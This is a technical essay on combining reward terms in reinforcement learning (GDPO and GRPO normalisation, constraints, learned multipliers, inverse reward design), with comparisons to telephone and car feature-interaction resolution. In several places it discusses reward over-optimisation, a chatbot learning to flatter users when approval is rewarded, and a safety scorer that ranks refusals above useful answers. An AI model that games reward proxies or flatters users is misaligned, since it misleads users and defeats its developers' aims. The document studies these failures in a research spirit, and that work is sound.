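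Verma's first explanation is that the terms were correlated, so their separate signals cancelled. This could be true of grounding and cost, because an agent that searches more finds better support but receives a larger penalty. It does not explain the case of correctness and grounding, because Verma says these improved together, and terms that rise together reinforce each other.

A second explanation is that the gate had already made separate normalisation redundant, although a gate does not always do this. Liu and colleagues also tried a gated term that rewarded a short answer only if it was correct. With that term, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME under GDPO and 53.3% under GRPO.

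The most convincing explanation is that normalisation reduced the influence of correctness. If five unrelated terms have equal spread and equal weight, each has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the advantage. Correctness then influences the advantage no more than avoiding repeated searches does. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, similarly criticises GDPO for treating safety as one of five normalised terms.

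Even with two terms, separate normalisation can push a correct answer far down the ranking. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct and that 15 have the right format, the exception being one of the correct ones:

| Response | Total score | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, right format | 1 | −0.72 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −2.78 |

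GRPO would treat the last two responses equally. GDPO penalises the correct one almost four times as heavily as the wrong one, because a rare failure lies many standard deviations from the mean. The developer may want this if a program cannot read a badly formatted answer, but not if the fault is a missing heading.

Verma called the four failures a "clean negative", which is too strong. The versions differed in their reward terms as well as in the arithmetic used to combine them, and the run they were compared with also used Clip-Cov, a separate technique for stabilising training. Verma also describes no counterpart to GDPO's batch step, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without that step.

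In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple study, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from separate normalisation on a different task, image captioning. They trained a model with reward terms for accuracy, coverage and fluent language. With separate normalisation, the model scored 52.0 on a test of correctness and completeness. With ordinary GRPO, it scored 38.0, below the 43.3 it had scored before training.

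The reason the terms had different spreads might reconcile these results. The spreads of Ye and colleagues' three terms expressed no priority, so equalising them removed only accidental differences. Verma's gated sum made correctness dominate on purpose, and equalising the terms removed that priority. Hu and colleagues had also chosen their weights deliberately, with 0.60 for passing every test, which may have left GDPO little to correct. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning routes for self-driving cars, raises a similar concern about GRPO's own division when a reward's scale expresses its priority. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the reasons for the spreads while keeping the task the same.

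A developer who uses GDPO should set the weights again after normalising, because normalising removes any priority that the rewards' original scales gave them. However, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that separate normalisation remains a way of weighting rewards, so terms that favour opposite changes to the model can still interfere.

### What to log during training

The total reward shows none of this, since it can rise while one term falls. The training code already calculates the score for each term, so recording more detail costs little:

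| Quantity to log | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average score on each term | One term improves at another's expense |
| Spread of each term within groups, after weighting | One term dominates, or another no longer separates responses |
| Covariance of each pair of terms | Terms cancel, or duplicate each other |
| Correlation of each term with the final advantage | Training follows a different term from the one intended |
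| Share of response pairs with nearly equal advantages | The arithmetic has erased differences between responses |
| Share of groups in which every total is equal | Many prompts teach the model nothing |

A term's correlation with the advantage is probably the most useful single figure, because it measures the term's influence after all the weighting and normalising. If it is 0.2 for correctness and 0.98 for readability, training is mostly optimising readability. The share of nearly equal pairs is a measure from *LightningRL* (2026), which calls it the Collapse Ratio and found that separate normalisation lowered it substantially.

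The relative spread of each reward term needs recording throughout the run. *SAW* (2026) tracked a tool-use model under GRPO and found that the relative spread of the correctness term fell almost to zero early in training, while that of the format term stayed much higher. Setting equal weights at the start therefore did not keep the two terms equally influential later.

Averages can also hide problems in extreme values. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO kept an almost perfect average score for length, but after about 400 steps the longest response in each batch grew sharply and correctness began to fall. The developer should therefore log the extremes and keep a sample of full responses, with their score on each term and their final advantage, to repeat the earlier check for responses that break a requirement but still score well.

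An agent's behaviour may change before any score does. In Verma's failed runs, the number of turns the agent took per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. Verma now treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning and immediately saves a copy of the model, so there is a working version to return to.

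## Deciding which term gives way

A training log can show that brevity is improving while correctness declines, but someone has to decide whether to allow that trade-off. Telephone and car engineers have tried several ways of making such decisions, most of which resemble methods for combining rewards.

### Orders and negotiation

The simplest method is a fixed order of precedence. When two features conflict, the system follows the higher one and ignores the lower. Zave's rule for busy lines and the order of the boxes in DFC both worked this way. A fixed order settles every conflict in advance, including ones nobody foresaw.

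Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, raised two objections to ordering features by priority. One is that a developer may have to consider up to n! orders for n features, or about 3.6 million for ten. This overstates the work, because a developer who can say which of any two features matters more can sort ten of them with at most 45 comparisons. The more serious objection is that when two features conflict, the higher-priority one takes full effect and the other is ignored, even if a compromise would have served both.

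Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method, which Bocovich and Atlee describe, looks for such a compromise by automated negotiation. Each feature has a program that represents it, and when two features conflict, their programs propose alternatives until they find one acceptable to both. In the call-screening case, they might settle on B's voice mail. A would not reach C, and B would still get A's message. Developers have to specify beforehand what each feature is for and which substitutes are acceptable. Negotiation also takes several rounds of messages, which is too slow for many safety-critical systems.

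### A rule for each shared variable

Bocovich and Atlee proposed writing a rule for each variable that features share, such as the car's acceleration, instead of ranking the features. Every feature sends its requested value to a small program called a resolver, which applies the rule and passes a single result to the car. The rule does not depend on which features sent the requests, so developers can add a feature without changing it.

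They wrote these rules for a car:

| Variable | Requests to consider first | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The driver's, then safety features', then the rest | Lowest |
| Steering angle | The driver's, then the rest | Average |
| Brake pressure | Safety features', then the driver's, then the rest | Highest, or the average of the safety requests if the car is swaying |
| Air flow in the cabin | Air quality, then temperature | Highest |
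| Warning chime | All together | Most urgent |
| Warning light | All together | Each in turn, strongest first |

Kästner and colleagues summarised this approach as picking the lowest suggested speed, but the acceleration rule also includes a short order of precedence. The driver ranks highest, so pressing the accelerator overrides a safety feature that would otherwise slow the car.

The 24 features in the case study made 276 pairs but shared only six variables, so six rules were enough. The study tested whether a formal language could express the rules, not how a car would drive with them, and Bocovich and Atlee said that for their purposes the rules did not have to be right. They also described averaging as a rule under which every feature wins, which is doubtful, because if one feature steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average steers the car into it.

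In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) tried the idea in the PreScan driving simulator, with 15 features and resolvers for speed, steering and warnings. This time emergency requests took priority, and for other requests the speed resolver chose the lowest acceleration.

Two of their changes to the original design affected the speed rule. A speed that is safe on a straight road may be too high in a bend, so they made the steering resolver send its angle to the speed resolver. The speed also fluctuated as the resolver kept applying its rule to new requests. For example, with cruise control set to 100 km/h and a speed limit of 90, the speed-limit feature corrected the car each time it went too fast. The speed became steadier when they had that feature send an upper bound instead of a target.

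In the longest test, a slower car cut in at 80 km/h. The simulated car braked, followed at a safe distance, and delayed a lane change until its blind spot was clear. Zibaeenejad and colleagues programmed the features themselves, and their evidence is mainly examples like this one, so it does not show how often the rules would fail.

To write a resolver, engineers must know which variables the features share and which values are safer. A lower speed is usually safer, but not for a car stalled on a railway crossing.

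### Weakening both requirements

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* uses the example of a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. One feature is meant to deliver the organ in time, while another lands the drone when its battery runs low. If turbulence drains the battery, a drone that ranks the features in a fixed order must either abandon the delivery or ignore the low battery. The proposed system might instead let the battery run a little lower before the drone must land.

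It uses a number called robustness to measure how well the drone meets each requirement. If the drone must stay above 5 metres and flies at 10, the robustness is 5. If its height at three successive moments is 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, the robustness is −2, because the lowest height is 2 metres too low. The designers also state the weakest version of each requirement they would accept.

When two features conflict, the system uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions. A solver then searches for actions that satisfy both features' requirements while weakening the requirements as little as possible in total. If no actions satisfy even the weakest acceptable versions of the requirements, the system follows one of the two features.

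The researchers tested this in a drone simulator with two pairs of features:

| Drone | Original requirement | Weakest acceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| Organ delivery | Fly fast enough to arrive in time | The same |
| Organ delivery | Land if the battery is below 40% | Land if it is below 20% |
| Surveillance | Stay more than 10 units from a pursuing drone | More than 2 units |
| Surveillance | If within 20 units of the boundary, move back beyond 20 | Move back beyond 2 |

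For each drone, they generated 25 random scenarios and compared weakening with a fixed order, putting each feature first in turn. Weakening gave a higher average robustness across the two requirements, though this measure somewhat favours weakening because its solver also works with robustness. For the organ drone, average robustness was negative under both methods because little compromise is possible between landing and flying on.

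The researchers also expected weakening to better guarantee that the drone would meet the minimum requirements, but it did not. In some surveillance scenarios the drone could no longer avoid the boundary. The worst robustness for the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with a fixed order. The researchers concluded that a fixed order may be better when one requirement is critical, as with emergency braking.

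The solver took about 0.28 seconds on average, which fitted into the drone's half-second control cycle. A more complicated system might need longer.

### Matching the methods to rewards

The table pairs these methods with ways of combining rewards. The pairings are inferences, and the last is loose.

| For features | For reward terms | What the designers must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Average the requests | Fixed weights | How much of one term is worth how much of another |
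| Fixed precedence | Strict priority order | Which term matters more in every situation |
| Take the lowest request | Take the worst score | That the scores are comparable |
| Weaken requirements down to a minimum | Constraints with learned multipliers | What level of each term is acceptable |
| Negotiate | Weights that change during training | What should make the weights change |

A rule for deciding which reward term gives way acts only during training, so the finished model may not follow it outside training, whereas a car's resolver applies its rule in every new situation.

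Taking the worst score also transfers imperfectly to reward terms. In the earlier example, the frank answer scored 0.80 for correctness and 0.50 for approval, while the flattering answer scored 0.60 and 0.62. Their worst scores are 0.50 and 0.60, so the flattering answer wins, whereas a plain sum would have favoured the frank one. The lowest-speed rule works because every request is in the same unit and slower is usually safer. There is no similar reason to treat a low approval score as more important than a low correctness score.

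### Three rules for the delivery robot

In the delivery robot example, the choice of rule changes the robot's behaviour. The slow building in the table is the earlier case of a true conflict, where the only route without a close pass (route A) takes 14 minutes, 4 minutes over the limit.

| Rule | Training building | New building | Slow building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 4 per close pass | A | B, one close pass | B, one close pass |
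| Strict priority: fewest close passes, then least time | A | A | A, 4 minutes late |
| Constraint: fewest close passes within 10 minutes | A | A | B, one close pass |

The priority order and the constraint both lead to a good route in the new building, because neither depends on how many minutes the shortcut saves. They give different results only in the slow building, where no route meets both requirements and the designers have to decide whether lateness or a close pass is worse. The order of the terms also matters, because the robot would take route B in all three buildings if the designers put speed first.

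This comparison assumes that the robot applies the rule afresh in each building. In training, developers often enforce a constraint through a penalty whose weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, the algorithm raises while the policy violates the constraint. Suppose the designers forbid close passes and reward speed. A multiplier μ then replaces the fixed weight, and the reward becomes 10 − t − μc, where μ starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each close pass.

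In the training building, the robot first takes route B and passes close to people twice, which raises μ to 2. Route A now scores 6 and route B scores 4, so the robot switches to A. It makes no more close passes there and μ stays at 2, so the constraint appears to have worked. But in the new building, a multiplier of 2 gives route B a score of 5 and route A only 1, so the robot takes B and passes close to someone again.

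In the earlier check of 300 buildings, the learned multiplier of 2 failed in 49 and the designers' original weight of 4 failed in 16. The multiplier did worse because it stopped rising once the penalty was high enough for the training building. If the algorithm kept adjusting it in the new building, the robot would make four more close passes before choosing route A. Developers who use learned multipliers therefore need training situations where the constraint is hard to meet.

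### When more reward means worse answers

A constraint can also limit how far training pushes an unreliable score. Reward models only approximate human judgement, and beyond some point a higher score may come with worse answers, a problem called over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, and believed they were the first to do so.

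The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward term, METEOR, compared the model's wording with the line in the original conversation. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Human ratings were too expensive, so they measured quality with an average of other automatic scores for vocabulary and diversity.

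They first trained the model on each term alone. As the term's score increased, quality rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality began to fall the proxy point. They then plotted quality against both scores and fitted a surface, which peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues attributed the shift to correlation between the terms, since training on one also changes the score on the other. They did not test this by varying the correlation, and the joint peak was an estimate that no run had reached. Still, a model trained towards it did better than one trained towards the separate points. A developer who finds a safe level for one term on its own may therefore have to search again after adding another.

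They compared fixed weights with several kinds of constraint, including these:

| Method | What training tries to do | Condition on each term's score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | Maximise a weighted sum without drifting far from the original model | None |
| All-PPO | The same | No higher than its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay as close as possible to the original model | At least its proxy point |
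| ξ-PPO | Stay as close as possible to the original model | Equal to its proxy point |

In ξ-PPO, the update for each term's multiplier is roughly

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (proxy point − current score).

The term's weight rises while its score is too low and falls while the score is too high. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

ξ-PPO produced the best quality, followed closely by μ-PPO, and both beat fixed weights. Only All-PPO kept both scores below their proxy points, and it did worse than the other two, probably because its training was less stable. So the best results came from holding the scores at their proxy points, not below them. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced quality. ξ-PPO also stayed more stable than fixed weights when the researchers trained both for three times as long.

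Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, the same number the researchers allowed for tuning the fixed weights. Another version adjusted the targets during a single run, by periodically measuring quality and moving towards better values. This saved much computation but sometimes settled on targets that were better than nearby values but not the best overall. All the methods need some access to the measure of quality that the developers really care about, which for a chatbot may mean paying people to rate answers.

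### Later work on constraints and changing weights

Capping a score does not necessarily stop the behaviour behind it from changing. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, retested the constraint with larger models but only one reward. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained a chatbot on the smaller models' scores. The constraint kept those scores near the chosen threshold, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score continued to change. Answers of different quality can get the same score, so a threshold found at one stage of training may not be the right stopping point later.

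Dai and colleagues also tried taking the worst score from four reward models that all measured the same thing. This avoids having to compare correctness with approval, but all four models can overrate an unfamiliar answer. When answers contained word choices that the reward model's training data did not support, a smaller model and the larger one agreed 58% of the time on which of two answers was better, compared with 76% for other answers. Their own method, which steers training away from unfamiliar answers, achieved the highest score from the larger model. They left extending it to several reward terms for future work.

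*SAW* (stage-aware weighting) changes the weights without any targets. Once nearly all responses score alike on a term, as happened with correctness in the tool-use run described earlier, the remaining differences are mostly noise. For each batch of responses, the method therefore calculates every term's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. The weight of term k is

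weight = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ).

The researchers added this weighting to GRPO and GDPO. The tool-use figures are percentages of correct answers, and the summaries are scored out of 20.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Tool use, 3 billion | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
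| Summaries, 1.5 billion | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

Most of the gains are small. Each figure averages four evaluations, so the figures do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. For the summaries, the same AI judge supplied the training reward and the final score, so the test could not have detected over-optimisation of the judge. The method adds less than 3% to the time for each training step. A 2025 method by Lu and colleagues, which sets weights by comparing how each term would change the model, added 159% to 189% and gave similar or slightly lower overall scores.

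Weighting by spread could be risky for a safety term. If a term gives 1 point for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and a share p of responses is safe, the term's CV is √((1 − p)/p). At 99% safe, this is about 0.10. A format term that half the responses satisfy has a CV of 1, so safety would get only 9% of the total weight. If safety fell to 90%, its share would rise to 25%, but by then ten times as many responses would be unsafe. *SAW* lets developers multiply the changing weights by fixed priorities. A priority of 10 for safety would make the two weights about equal at 99%, but someone still has to choose that number. The published experiments used only two terms, neither of them for safety.

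### Is a priority order easier to check?

Designers who distrust weights could put their reward terms in a strict order, but they could get the order wrong too. Zibaeenejad and colleagues warned that there may be no single order that suits every conflict. For the car doors described earlier, unlocking should take precedence after an accident and locking during a theft, so either order is wrong in one of the two cases. Similarly, a robot that puts avoiding close passes first would arrive four hours late to avoid a single one.

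A strict order also lets the top term decide every comparison in which its scores differ, even if the difference is an error. Suppose safety comes before helpfulness, and a learned safety scorer gives 1.00 to a refusal and 0.99 to a harmless, useful answer. The refusal ranks higher, because helpfulness counts only when the safety scores are exactly tied. With a weighted sum, helpfulness could outweigh the 0.01 difference. The designers could treat all safety scores above 0.95 as equal, but they would then have to choose and justify that threshold.

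Defenders of a priority order can reply that anyone can understand and dispute "avoid close passes before saving time", while few people would spot the assumption about shortcuts in a weight of 4. Multiplying one term's scores by ten also leaves the order unchanged, but could let that term dominate a weighted sum.

This reply is right about what the designers intended but less right about what will happen. IEE's engineers could read the integration rules they had written for their self-driving system, but a search still found failures they hadn't known about. A priority order therefore needs testing as much as weights do.

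Strict orders and weights also differ less than they seem to. In the 300 buildings, no shortcut saves more than nine minutes, so a weight of 9 per close pass leads to the same choices as putting close passes first. Using a strict order means assuming that no gain on the lower term could justify any loss on the higher one. That may be true when the lower term is saving time and the higher one is avoiding injury, but it is plainly false for brevity and warmth.

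It therefore seems better to put a few requirements in order of priority and weight the rest, much as Bocovich and Atlee put requests into a few groups and combined the values within each. In the flattery example, designers could first require a correctness score of at least 0.75 and then add up approval and warmth. The frank answer passes with 0.80, while the flattering one fails with 0.60 regardless of its approval and warmth scores. The designers would also have to specify what happens when a question is so hard that no answer reaches 0.75, as the drone needed a fallback for when it could not meet even the minimum requirements.

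## Handling interactions in environments nobody tested

Deciding which feature should give way is easiest for someone who knows all the features and can foresee their conflicts. Telephone companies lost much of this knowledge when other companies began to sell services on their networks, so some researchers tried to handle interactions while calls were in progress. AI developers have a related problem when a trained model is used in situations that its training did not include.

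### Features from rival companies

Experienced designers used to resolve interactions between telephone features by hand. As Reiff-Marganiec (2002) explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, this worked because there were few features, and the company that built the exchange had usually written most of them. After deregulation, an operator might first encounter a competitor's feature when a customer used it. Even the operator's own software was hard to analyse, because it had grown over decades and its documentation was often missing or out of date.

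The choice of method therefore depended on who owned the features. Calder and colleagues reported the view that most existing methods would still work for services from a single provider. For services from different providers, an operator could use only run-time methods that did not need detailed knowledge of each service.

### Trying the alternatives during a call

In *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment*, Marples, Magill and Smith (1995) borrowed a technique from databases, which can make a group of changes provisionally and then either keep them (commit) or restore the earlier state (roll back). In their design, features only propose responses to an event, and a program called the feature manager accepts or rejects the proposals. They found that this detected interactions effectively and required only minimal changes to existing features.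 Marples and Magill (1998) continued the work in *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features*.

Suppose B has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and A calls while B is talking to someone else. In simplified form, the manager works like this:

1. Each feature runs inside a wrapper that can copy it. Before passing on the news of A's call, the manager has every wrapper save its feature's current state.
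2. The manager sends the event to all the features and collects their responses. Call waiting proposes a beep for B, and forwarding proposes sending the call to C.
3. Because two features have responded to one event, the manager treats this as a possible interaction.
4. It feeds the first proposal back to the features as if it had already happened, then does the same with any further responses until there are none. The resulting sequence is one way the call could go. A single proposal also goes through this step, since it might trigger another feature.
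5. The manager restores the saved states and tries the other proposal. It ends up with a tree of possible outcomes.
6. Someone or something picks an outcome. The manager commits to it by sending the messages to the telephones and putting each feature in the matching state.

The telephones receive nothing until the last step, so nobody hears the rejected alternatives. The manager only has to intercept the messages and be able to reset the features, and it never reads the features' code.

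The weak point was choosing the outcome. In an early version, the network operator's staff chose one the first time a conflict occurred, and the manager reused their choice after that. Reiff-Marganiec automated this step with general rules. The manager first discards any outcome with contradictory messages, such as one that both splits the bill and charges all of it to the person called. Among the rest, it prefers outcomes that let the most features proceed, and it can then apply priorities. The rules refer to types of message, not particular features, so they can cover a feature that nobody has analysed.

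Reiff-Marganiec tried this on 105 pairs of features and resolved every case in which two features demanded incompatible actions. The same rules also worked in several tests with four to seven features. However, he had derived the rules by studying such outcomes, so the tests are weaker evidence about features of a new kind. The manager also slowed down as more features responded at once, taking 0.06 seconds to build the tree with four features but 32 seconds with seven. Discarding bad outcomes while building the tree cut the 32 seconds to 19, nearly all of it spent in one inefficient lookup.

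A more basic limit is that each exchange in a public network controls only its own side of a call. The manager can compare B's call waiting with B's forwarding, but it cannot detect a conflict between A's call screening and B's forwarding. It also cannot undo a decision once it has committed to it. If A forwards calls to B and B forwards them to A, each exchange's decision is reasonable on its own, but the call loops between them.

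### Recording features in a closed environment

Another way to learn about a feature without its code is to watch it run alone. Tsang and Magill (1998), in *The network operator's perspective*, proposed recording each feature's correct behaviour, its "signature", in a test environment. During real calls, a program looks for deviations from that signature. It can predict and avoid some interactions, and it handles the others by returning the call to a known state.

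This applies the standard definition of an interaction, because the signature shows what the feature does when nothing interferes with it. It also suits old equipment. Calder and colleagues noted that an operator can record the behaviour of an entire existing exchange as one feature, even if nobody fully understands the code. However, the manager needs a central store of signatures, which grows with the number of features.

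Hybrid methods combine analysis before release with decisions during the call. For example, Reiff-Marganiec worked out the rules in advance, and the manager applied them at run time. In a paper on these methods, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues assumed that the companies involved "cannot or will not exchange information." A second hybrid uses short feature descriptions like those in Kolberg and Magill's filter. When one feature's action triggers another during a call, a program looks up both descriptions and applies four rules to them.

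In *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues tested the two hybrids on 49 scenarios involving ten features. They judged that Reiff-Marganiec's method found the best outcome in all 28 scenarios where several features responded to the same event. For the other 21, where one feature triggered another, they conceded that the decision was sometimes subjective. A caller who reaches an unexpected person through forwarding may be annoyed or grateful, and nobody can tell which from the network messages.

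### Why dropping the call was good enough

Few run-time systems reached industry. Calder and colleagues knew of only two industrial implementations, Touring Machine and Mitel's MediaPath, and both used negotiation between features. They could only speculate about the reasons. Companies may have handled the interactions they had met so far at design time, and the necessary network changes had proved too expensive. Checking every event also slows a system that has to respond immediately. Kolberg and Magill blamed a wider neglect of business issues, since many of the proposed methods required detailed knowledge of the services or very complex formal models.

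Many of the run-time methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues questioned whether this was a bad solution. A single call is very cheap, so losing it at most annoys the users. Finding a better outcome takes computing time, and the result may still confuse them.

Some AI systems have an equally low-risk fallback. A chatbot can decline to answer, and a delivery robot can stop and ask for help. But a car in fast traffic can't safely stop where it is, and an AI agent that quits halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before. Rolling back is also harder. Reiff-Marganiec assumed that features had no side effects beyond a few well-known variables, such as the status of a line, which isn't true of an agent that has sent an e-mail.

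A fallback also needs a trigger. The feature manager can detect that two features have responded to the same event, but a flattered user may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

### Reward terms finish their work before release

This difference in timing is the main obstacle to using run-time methods for rewards. Call waiting and call forwarding are both running when the second call arrives, so a manager can intercept their competing messages. When a user asks a chatbot a question, usually only the model is running, not the correctness and approval terms that helped to train it. Developers therefore have to find conflicts between those terms by checking the model's answers and actions against stated requirements.

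Developers can borrow part of Tsang and Magill's signature method. Before release, they could record how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and then watch for changes in that rate. But Tsang and Magill recorded each feature alone, whereas this record would describe a model already trained on all the reward terms, so any flattery already present would become part of the supposedly correct behaviour.

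In some systems, the reward terms remain active after release, for example because training continues. If a company keeps updating a model on users' ratings, each update can create a new conflict, even after months of good behaviour. The developers can use the training logs described earlier and test each version before it replaces the last.

Something like a feature manager is possible when a system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward score. In the earlier example, the flattering answer has the highest total across all three terms, but a program that looks at the separate scores can detect that the frank one scores higher on correctness. It could then apply a rule, such as the minimum correctness score suggested earlier.

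Such a program can only choose among the answers the model writes. If the model gives a frank answer just 5% of the time after training, a set of eight independent answers will include a frank one about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). In the remaining cases, the program has no frank answer to choose, whatever rule it uses.

A robot that plans with its reward is a third case, because it reapplies the weights in every new environment. The next two methods are for such robots.

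### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should not take its written reward literally in an unfamiliar environment. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and weaker evidence of what the designer wants in others.

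Their method starts from a model of the designer. It assumes that people are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they truly want in the training environment. For a reward that is a weighted sum, the assumption is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a possible set of true weights. The list φ̃ describes what the robot does in the training environment when it follows w̃, such as how many minutes it takes and how many close passes it makes. The product w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true set. β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is zero, the designer picks weights at random, and when it is high, the designer almost always picks weights that produce the best behaviour.

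Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to compute how it would behave under each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

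The delivery robot shows what the calculation does. Its designers wrote a weight of 4 for each close pass, though any weight above 1 would have led to the same route in the training building. Suppose the true weight could be 0, 2, 4, 8 or 10, all equally likely at first, that the designers could have written any of these, and that β is 1. The middle column of the table gives the probabilities after they write 4:

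| Possible true weight | After writing 4 for the training building | After also writing 8 for the new building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 23.2% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 51.2% |

The robot learns that a weight of 0 is unlikely, since designers who didn't mind close passes would probably have written a reward that favoured the faster route. It learns almost nothing about which of the other four weights is right, and this uncertainty is appropriate because nothing in the training building distinguished between them.

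The robot still has to choose a route without knowing the true weight, w. In the new building, route A scores 1, while route B, with its one close pass, scores 7 − w. The average weight in the middle column is about 5.5, so B scores about 1.5 on average and still beats A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst plausible case instead. Route B could score as little as −3, if the weight is 10, while route A scores 1 whatever the weight, so the robot takes A.

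They pointed out that the choice made by worst-case planning can depend on the reference point used to count features. Suppose the robot counted close passes relative to route B. Route B would then have none and route A would have −1, so B would score 7 and A would score 1 + w. The worst case for A is now 1, when w = 0, so the robot takes B, although nothing about the building has changed. They compared three reference points, and the robot's average behaviour in training worked best. The delivery robot made no close passes in training, so with this reference point it takes route A.

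### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had lava on 5% of the squares, which the designer's reward had not taken into account. A robot that took the reward literally might drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design could work out that the training maps gave no evidence about the value of lava, and avoid it.

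In a second test, two sensors had agreed on every training square, but on the test maps lava gave one sensor the same reading as grass and the other the same reading as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. In both tests, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward as written.

In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no category for lava. When the designer's reward was fitted directly to those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. This result is discouraging for language models, whose rewards often come from learned scorers that can make the same kind of mistake.

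The method has other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied only rewards that were weighted sums, in worlds small enough for the robot to plan its route exactly. They also assumed that the designer's errors followed a simple pattern. Most importantly, the method treats the behaviour in training as roughly what the designer wanted. If a chatbot flattered its testers and nobody noticed, the method would count the flattery as evidence of what the testers wanted.

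*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up an earlier suggestion that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. It had the designer compare possible rewards. It also allowed the true reward to lie outside the set of rewards the designer could write, so the robot can consider a penalty for lava even if the designer had no way to express one.

Dai and colleagues' 2025 chatbot experiment, described earlier, resembles this cautious planning because it took the worst score from four reward models. Its uncertainty came from differences between the four models rather than from a record of the situations the designers had considered.

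### Writing one reward for each environment

A designer who tests a reward in several environments often finds that fixing the behaviour in one spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then inferred a common one. They treated each written reward as a separate piece of evidence about the true weights, here called θ:

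P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ).

Each θ̃ is the reward written for one environment M, and each factor uses the same model of the designer as before. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer chose each reward based only on the true reward and that environment, not on the rewards written for the others.

The last column of the earlier table applies this to the delivery robot. Suppose the designers also look at the new building and write a weight of 8 for it, which makes the robot take route A there. The two highest weights are now the most probable, and the average rises to about 8.8. In the earlier check of 300 buildings, a weight of 8.8 would fail in one, whereas the original weight of 4 failed in 16.

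Averaging the two written weights would give a weight of 6, which fails in six buildings. The inference does better because it treats the 4 as evidence only that the weight is probably above 1. The new building showed that the weight had to be above 6, and the earlier choice of 4 is only weak evidence against that.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online. Thirty of them used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant wrote both a single reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each one. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. The reward inferred from them also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by not behaving optimally.

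Part of this gain could have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing up the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards people had written for all the environments together. In the grid worlds this improved those rewards, but the rewards written separately for each environment still did better.

In further experiments, dividing the task helped most when each grid world contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the trade-offs were easy whether or not the task was divided. With all five, people had to set every weight every time, so they gained nothing from separating the worlds. Dividing the task lowered regret with three, five, seven or nine worlds, but it clearly saved time only with five.

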